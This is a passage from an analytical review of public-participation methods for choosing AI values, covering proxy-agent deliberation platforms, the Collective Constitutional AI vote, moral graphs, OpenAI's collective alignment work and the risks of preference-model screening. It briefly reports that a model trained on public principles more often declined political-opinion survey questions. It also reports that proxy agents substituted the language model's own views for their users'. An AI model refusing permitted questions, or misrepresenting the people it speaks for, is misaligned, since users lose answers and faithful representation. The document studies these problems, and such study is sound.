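Consulting everyone a decision affects is often impractical, so some developers are building AI agents that take part in discussions on a person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website for such agents. A user's agent interviews her and saves notes about her views. At intervals she sets, it looks for open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the candidate statements and can propose one of its own. The platform then picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.

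When someone proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking. Until an agent next updates its ranking, the election includes a neutral judgment that neither the agent nor its user has made.

Low and colleagues tested whether the agents' opinions were as varied as one would expect from different people. Opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity score of 0.745 when agents wrote them from their saved notes, and 0.649 when they were written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial notes about their users. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

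This suggests that the language model was partly filling gaps with its own views. But the comparison includes only 33 opinions written after topic interviews, against 766 written from notes, and users who completed an interview may already have had stronger views.

Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email asks them to review something their agent has done. But of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many may never have looked. When a user corrects her agent's notes, the change affects only future discussions, and earlier opinions stay as they were unless she finds and edits each one.

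The researchers also used two AI judges to test whether the winning statements represented the participants. The judges received each agent's profile and opinion, then compared the platform's winner with a statement a language model wrote from a single prompt. Over ten discussions, one judge preferred the platform's winner in 62% of decisive comparisons and the other in 93%. A version of the prompt that asked for specific proposals scored 26% with the first judge and 87% with the second. These judges can't replace asking the users, because they disagreed widely and their only information about the users came from the agents' own records.

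Both judges did agree that the specific prompt produced more practical statements. On a five-point scale of how directly a policymaker could act on the text, they gave its statements 3.9 and 2.9, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for the platform's winners. Tessler, Evans and colleagues raise a related concern that the Habermas Machine might produce short, bland statements if it sought endorsement from very large groups.

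These tests measure variety, AI judgments and how often people make corrections, but not whether an agent's opinion matches what its user would have written. Researchers could check this by having users write their own opinions and rank the statements before seeing what their agents did. Low and colleagues cite Jarrett and colleagues' definition, under which an agent represents someone if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person present. This standard is too easy to meet for members of a minority, because when four people outvote a fifth, the outcome stays the same even if the fifth person's agent votes with the majority.

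All of Habermolt's agents belong to people who set them up. An agent for someone who never answered a question would have to rely on a description of her or of a group she belongs to. Flechtner's experiments are closer to this case. In them, groups of five AI agents discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were built on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Measured by the distance between members' survey answers, the AI groups started out about a third as diverse as the human ones (6.5 against 18.8). After discussion, the index rose by about 0.03 in the AI groups given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 in the assemblies.

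Flechtner then gave the agents personas based on clusters of real participants' answers. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, so the personas seem to have exaggerated the differences between people. In the human assemblies, policy rankings converged more than views on the considerations did. In the AI groups, views on the considerations converged while the policy rankings barely changed, as if the agents were adjusting their reasons to fit the policies they already supported.

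This was a pilot with 60 discussions, three topics and two models, so the pattern may not hold more widely. It also tested how agents behave in a discussion, which matters less if a developer only wants them to rate statements. But even with personas drawn from real survey answers, the agents didn't behave like the people they represented, and a developer building agents for an unseen population wouldn't have those answers.

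## Can preference models help select value statements for an AI system?

In three projects since 2023, members of the public have helped choose value statements for AI systems. They voted on statements or ranked chatbot replies, and the results came from vote counts, decisions by the developer's staff, or both. None of the projects used a preference model to make the final choice.

### Voting on a constitution

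*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles. A language model compares possible replies according to the principles, and Anthropic uses its judgments in training much as it would use human ratings. The experiment tested what would happen if the public supplied the principles.

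The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements. Staff reduced these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, such as reporting illegal activity.

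Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. The researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. If everyone in one group agreed with a statement, it still needed 72.3% agreement in the other, however small that group was. The rule therefore protects a minority, but only if its members took part and voted similarly enough for Polis to treat them as a group.

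Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 139 per statement. If each statement's votes were split evenly between two groups, a borderline statement's score would have a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close to the cut-off, and a second sample of Americans would have produced a somewhat different list.

Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Nobody voted on the merged versions. If 90% of people agree with each of two statements, as few as 80% may agree with both.

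About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. To measure the effect, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test.

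Human raters found little difference between the two models in helpfulness. For harmlessness, they rated the model with Anthropic's constitution 22 Elo points higher, which means they would prefer it about 53% of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", presumably by mistake.) Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measures how closely either model followed its constitution.

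### Voting on which value is wiser

When people vote on short statements, they can agree on text that means very little. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, cite a principle from the public constitution, which is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Two people can support it while wanting quite different responses.

Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, asks people what they pay attention to when making a choice. They recruited 500 Americans to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions for a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice on whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider and summarised each person's answers on a "values card", which the person could edit.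 One consideration was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people in her life with more experience.

GPT-4 also wrote stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which gives a value more weight when the values pointing to it rank highly. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the judgment about A and B also raises D's score.

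The process produced 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their value had a fair position. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so its effect on a trained model is unknown.

People voted on every arrow, but GPT-4 strongly influenced what they voted on. It wrote each story to make the change in values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been partly agreeing with the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise the risk of model bias. A developer could measure this bias by showing other participants a story with the same two values in the opposite order.

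The graph may help people with relevant experience even when they are few. The researchers found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as the researchers added votes from more people, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. This is one value on one topic, so it is more a reason for further tests than evidence that the method protects minorities.

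### Ranking replies

OpenAI asked people about behaviour and derived principles from their answers. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, rather than voting on the text of the Spec. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

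GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, used the Spec to rank the same replies, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read participants' rankings and reasons and wrote proposals. In the other, a language model wrote proposals, and software kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants' rankings. Of the three projects, OpenAI's came closest to letting a model select value statements, although the ranking model applied the written Spec and had not been trained on the participants' choices.

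Staff made the final decisions, adopting some proposals and deferring or rejecting others. They considered risks that the participants had not been asked to consider, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they supported the final proposals. The published figures measure how well the Spec matched people's rankings, but not how the changes affected a trained model.

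Public input has an advisory role in OpenAI's Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says many changes since the first version in 2024 came from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations, but doesn't say how many came from each. At Anthropic, the public constitution shaped an experimental model, but the experiment doesn't show whether the constitution Anthropic uses in 2026 contains any of the public's wording.

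### Where a model could help

Drafting is the safest use of a model, because people can vote against a bad draft. The model doesn't need to predict votes accurately, but it must preserve what people meant. The main danger is that it leaves something out. When OpenAI compared its two methods, the researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the automated method missed this. People can check drafts that summarise their views, as participants did with their values cards. They should also be able to submit their own wording without going through the model.

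Predicting missing votes is harder. Each participant in the Polis experiment voted on about 14% of the statements, and a personal preference model could fill in the rest. Its predictions would have to match the level of support in each group, because group-aware consensus depends on percentages as well as on the order of the statements. Suppose 90% of both groups support a statement, which gives a score of 0.81. A model that is right about 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents predicts support of

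$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

in each group. The predicted score is then 0.55, so a very popular statement misses the cut-off. Biased errors can also do the reverse and let an unpopular statement win on votes that nobody cast.

To check for this, the developer can hide some real votes from the model, compare predicted with actual support in each group, and correct the predictions. The developer should also publish the result based on real votes alone. A model may not be worth the trouble, since 139 real votes are enough to estimate a statement's overall support to within about six percentage points.

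To make the final choice, a model would have to identify the right winner in every population, and a developer can't confirm that it has without asking people. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't give people the chance to think about the text, change their minds or refuse. An error does the most harm at this stage, because nobody votes on the statement before the developer uses it in training. The developer also has little need for a model here. Participants in the Polis experiment cast 38 votes each on average, so everyone could vote on each statement in a shortlist of 20. The ballot should let them reject all 20.

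Screening, in which a model removes weak candidate statements before the vote, would save the most work. Errors are also easiest to miss at this stage, because voters can't choose a statement they never see. The model's accuracy should be measured as the share of each population's favourite statements that it keeps.

### How screening can lose a statement

Suppose a developer has 200 candidate statements and uses a model trained on British ratings to keep the 20 with the highest predicted approval. One candidate says that an assistant should address older people formally unless they ask it not to. The model predicts 48% approval, below the 75% cut-off, so the developer drops the statement. In Brazil, 88% of people would approve of it, which would put it in the top five there. But Brazilians vote only on the 20 statements the developer kept. They may like those too, and the vote would then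 look like a success even though it left out one of their top five.

Pairwise accuracy wouldn't reveal the loss. Two hundred statements make 19,900 pairs, and each statement appears in 199 of them. If the model got all 199 wrong, its accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

One way to check the screening is random retention, which means putting a random sample of the 180 rejected statements back on the ballot. If 400 Brazilians are going to vote, the developer could add the same 20 rejected statements to every ballot. A single wrongly rejected statement would have only an 11% chance of being among them. But if the model had wrongly rejected ten statements, there would be a 70% chance of including at least one, and voters' high approval of it would show that the screening was failing.

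Adding a different random five to each ballot works better. Each rejected statement then gets about 11 votes, and the developer can look again at any that at least 9 people approve. The third option is to survey a small local sample before the cut. If 100 Brazilians rate 40 statements each, every statement gets 20 ratings, and the developer can keep any that at least 15 people approve. The table compares the three checks, assuming that half of Brazilians approve of each of the other statements being checked.

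| Check in Brazil | Extra ratings | Chance of finding the lost statement | Other statements flagged by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 20 rejected statements on all 400 ballots | 8,000 | 11% | Almost none |
| Different 5 rejected statements on each of 400 ballots | 2,000 | 86% | About 6 |
| 100 people rate 40 statements each before the cut | 4,000 | 97% | About 4 |

Either of the last two checks would probably find the statement, and a second round of voting could remove the false alarms. Brazilians also need to be able to propose statements, because the checks can only find statements that someone has already written.

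After finding the statement, the developer still has to decide whether to adopt it. If each country counts as a group, 88% approval in Brazil and 48% in Britain give a group-aware consensus of 0.42, far below the cut-off in the Polis experiment. The developer might reasonably adopt it for Brazil alone. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values.

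*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project, shows the kind of statement that can be lost when a list is shortened. It used criteria for judging replies that participants in the 2025 study had written or rated. The researchers used language models and human review to cut these from an average of 15 per prompt to about four. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a request for Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, but the short list left it out.

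There may have been a good reason, because another criterion was that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary. However, Hitzig and colleagues say their short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. They don't report what people in Senegal would have kept.

### From policies to values

A preference model trained on policy statements, like those built by Bakker, Tessler and their colleagues, may not predict agreement with value statements.

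Klingefjord and colleagues give one reason to expect a difference. People who disagree about abortion law may still agree that a chatbot should help a frightened girl find someone experienced to talk to. In their study, participants who began with ideological slogans were as likely as the others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. This is indirect evidence that a person's political position is a poor guide to their values, but the finding measures satisfaction with the process, not whether policy ratings predict ratings of value statements.

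Value statements can also make a model look better than it is, because so many people agree with them. For the median statement in the Polis experiment, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points. If nobody had passed on that statement, always predicting the majority's vote would have been right 87.5% of the time.

A fair test would therefore focus on value statements that people disagree about. Like the test for a new country, it would train one model on a group's policy ratings and another on the same group's ratings of value statements, then compare how well the two models predict new people's ratings of the disputed statements.

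### From principles to behaviour

People may also endorse a principle but dislike what it makes a chatbot do. Hitzig and colleagues collected data that allow a partial test of this. They scored new replies to 140 prompts by how well each reply met the participants' criteria, then asked 982 people to rank the replies. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new.

Both returning and new participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. Some of the mismatches are unavoidable with a pooled score. The scores agreed with the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs.

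Even the 75% may overstate how well principles predict preferences. Some of the new replies had been rewritten to meet the criteria, and the rewriting may have improved them in other ways. On the original replies, the scores matched the group's ranking on only 58% to 61% of pairs, although participants had seen those replies before rating or writing the criteria. The researchers caution that the two sets of replies are hard to compare. Still, a developer who knows which criteria people endorse also needs to show them the resulting replies.

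The scores worked about as well for the new participants, which is encouraging because they came from 31 countries. But there were fewer than ten new participants per country on average, too few to show that the criteria predict preferences in any particular country.

The Polis experiment shows how a model's behaviour can diverge from the principles it was trained on. Participants supported principles about being unbiased, and the model trained on those principles more often declined to answer survey questions about political opinions. Huang and colleagues think the principles probably caused this. Some people who voted for an unbiased chatbot may have wanted a balanced answer instead of a refusal. The raters who compared the finished models were recruited separately, so their judgments don't show whether the voters got what they wanted.

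A developer could find out by training one model with a principle and one without it, then showing replies from both to the people who voted for the principle, without saying which was which.

### Who should take part, and how much should their votes count?

Huang and colleagues argue for wider participation partly because the people most exposed to a harm are well placed to recognise it. Their results offer some support for this. The public's constitution had a specific focus on accessibility that Anthropic's lacked, and the public model's reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability.

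The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the ones a fair process produces. This argument is harder to apply to an unseen population, whose members have no reason to accept a process that didn't include them.

Participation can also improve technical rules. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how public consultation changed the way the United States allocates donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new algorithm, but the process took 20 years. The researchers hope AI could make such consultation faster.

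OpenAI tried to encourage faster methods in 2023 with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which gave ten teams $100,000 each. The moral graph and generative social choice projects were among them. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, analysed the teams' reports and interviewed or emailed representatives of six. They applaud the variety of the experiments but identify six assumptions behind most of them:

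- participation must work at a large scale
- it should concern a single general-purpose model
- one form of participation suits everyone
- the aim is to extract principles
- people should reach consensus on the principles
- participants should be a representative sample

The last assumption is a problem for small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in a representative sample of 1,000, and the others could easily outvote them. Moats and Ganguly suggest working directly with particular communities, as the Ubuntu-AI team did when it worked with African artists to design an image generator that would credit and pay them for their work.

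They also point out that principles don't specify how to apply them or what to do when they conflict. The Case Law for AI team instead asked people to choose replies to specific situations, such as a guest who won't leave someone's flat, and varied details such as where the flat was. This comes closer to testing whether people endorse the behaviour, but a developer would need a very large number of cases.

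The most serious criticism of the pilots is that their results weren't binding, as OpenAI had said openly. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris, of the organisation Popvox, who called participation with nothing at stake "market research". The objection applies equally to a selection process with a perfect preference model, because accurate predictions give people no power over the outcome.

Moats and Ganguly also ran a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata. They expected the teachers to object to Western examples in quizzes written by ChatGPT, such as a sentence about a fox, but the teachers didn't mind the fox. One worried instead that if teachers across the country used ChatGPT, the quizzes would become so similar that students could predict the questions. The group was informal and recruited through personal contacts, so it is weak evidence about Indian teachers in general. But it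 shows why people need to be able to raise their own concerns, since a model that ranked prepared statements about cultural sensitivity would never have identified this one.

OpenAI had not replied to Moats and Ganguly's request for comment when their article appeared in May 2025. Its collective alignment study, published three months later, addresses some of their objections. Participants judged specific replies instead of abstract principles, and the results led to changes in a document that OpenAI uses. OpenAI lists the small sample, the English requirement and doubts about legitimacy among the study's limitations.

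The study doesn't answer the objection about binding results, because staff could reject any proposal. OpenAI's argument for keeping a veto is reasonable, since someone judging one political message can't see the risk of a chatbot sending millions of them. But the company could keep the veto and still ask participants to vote on the final wording.
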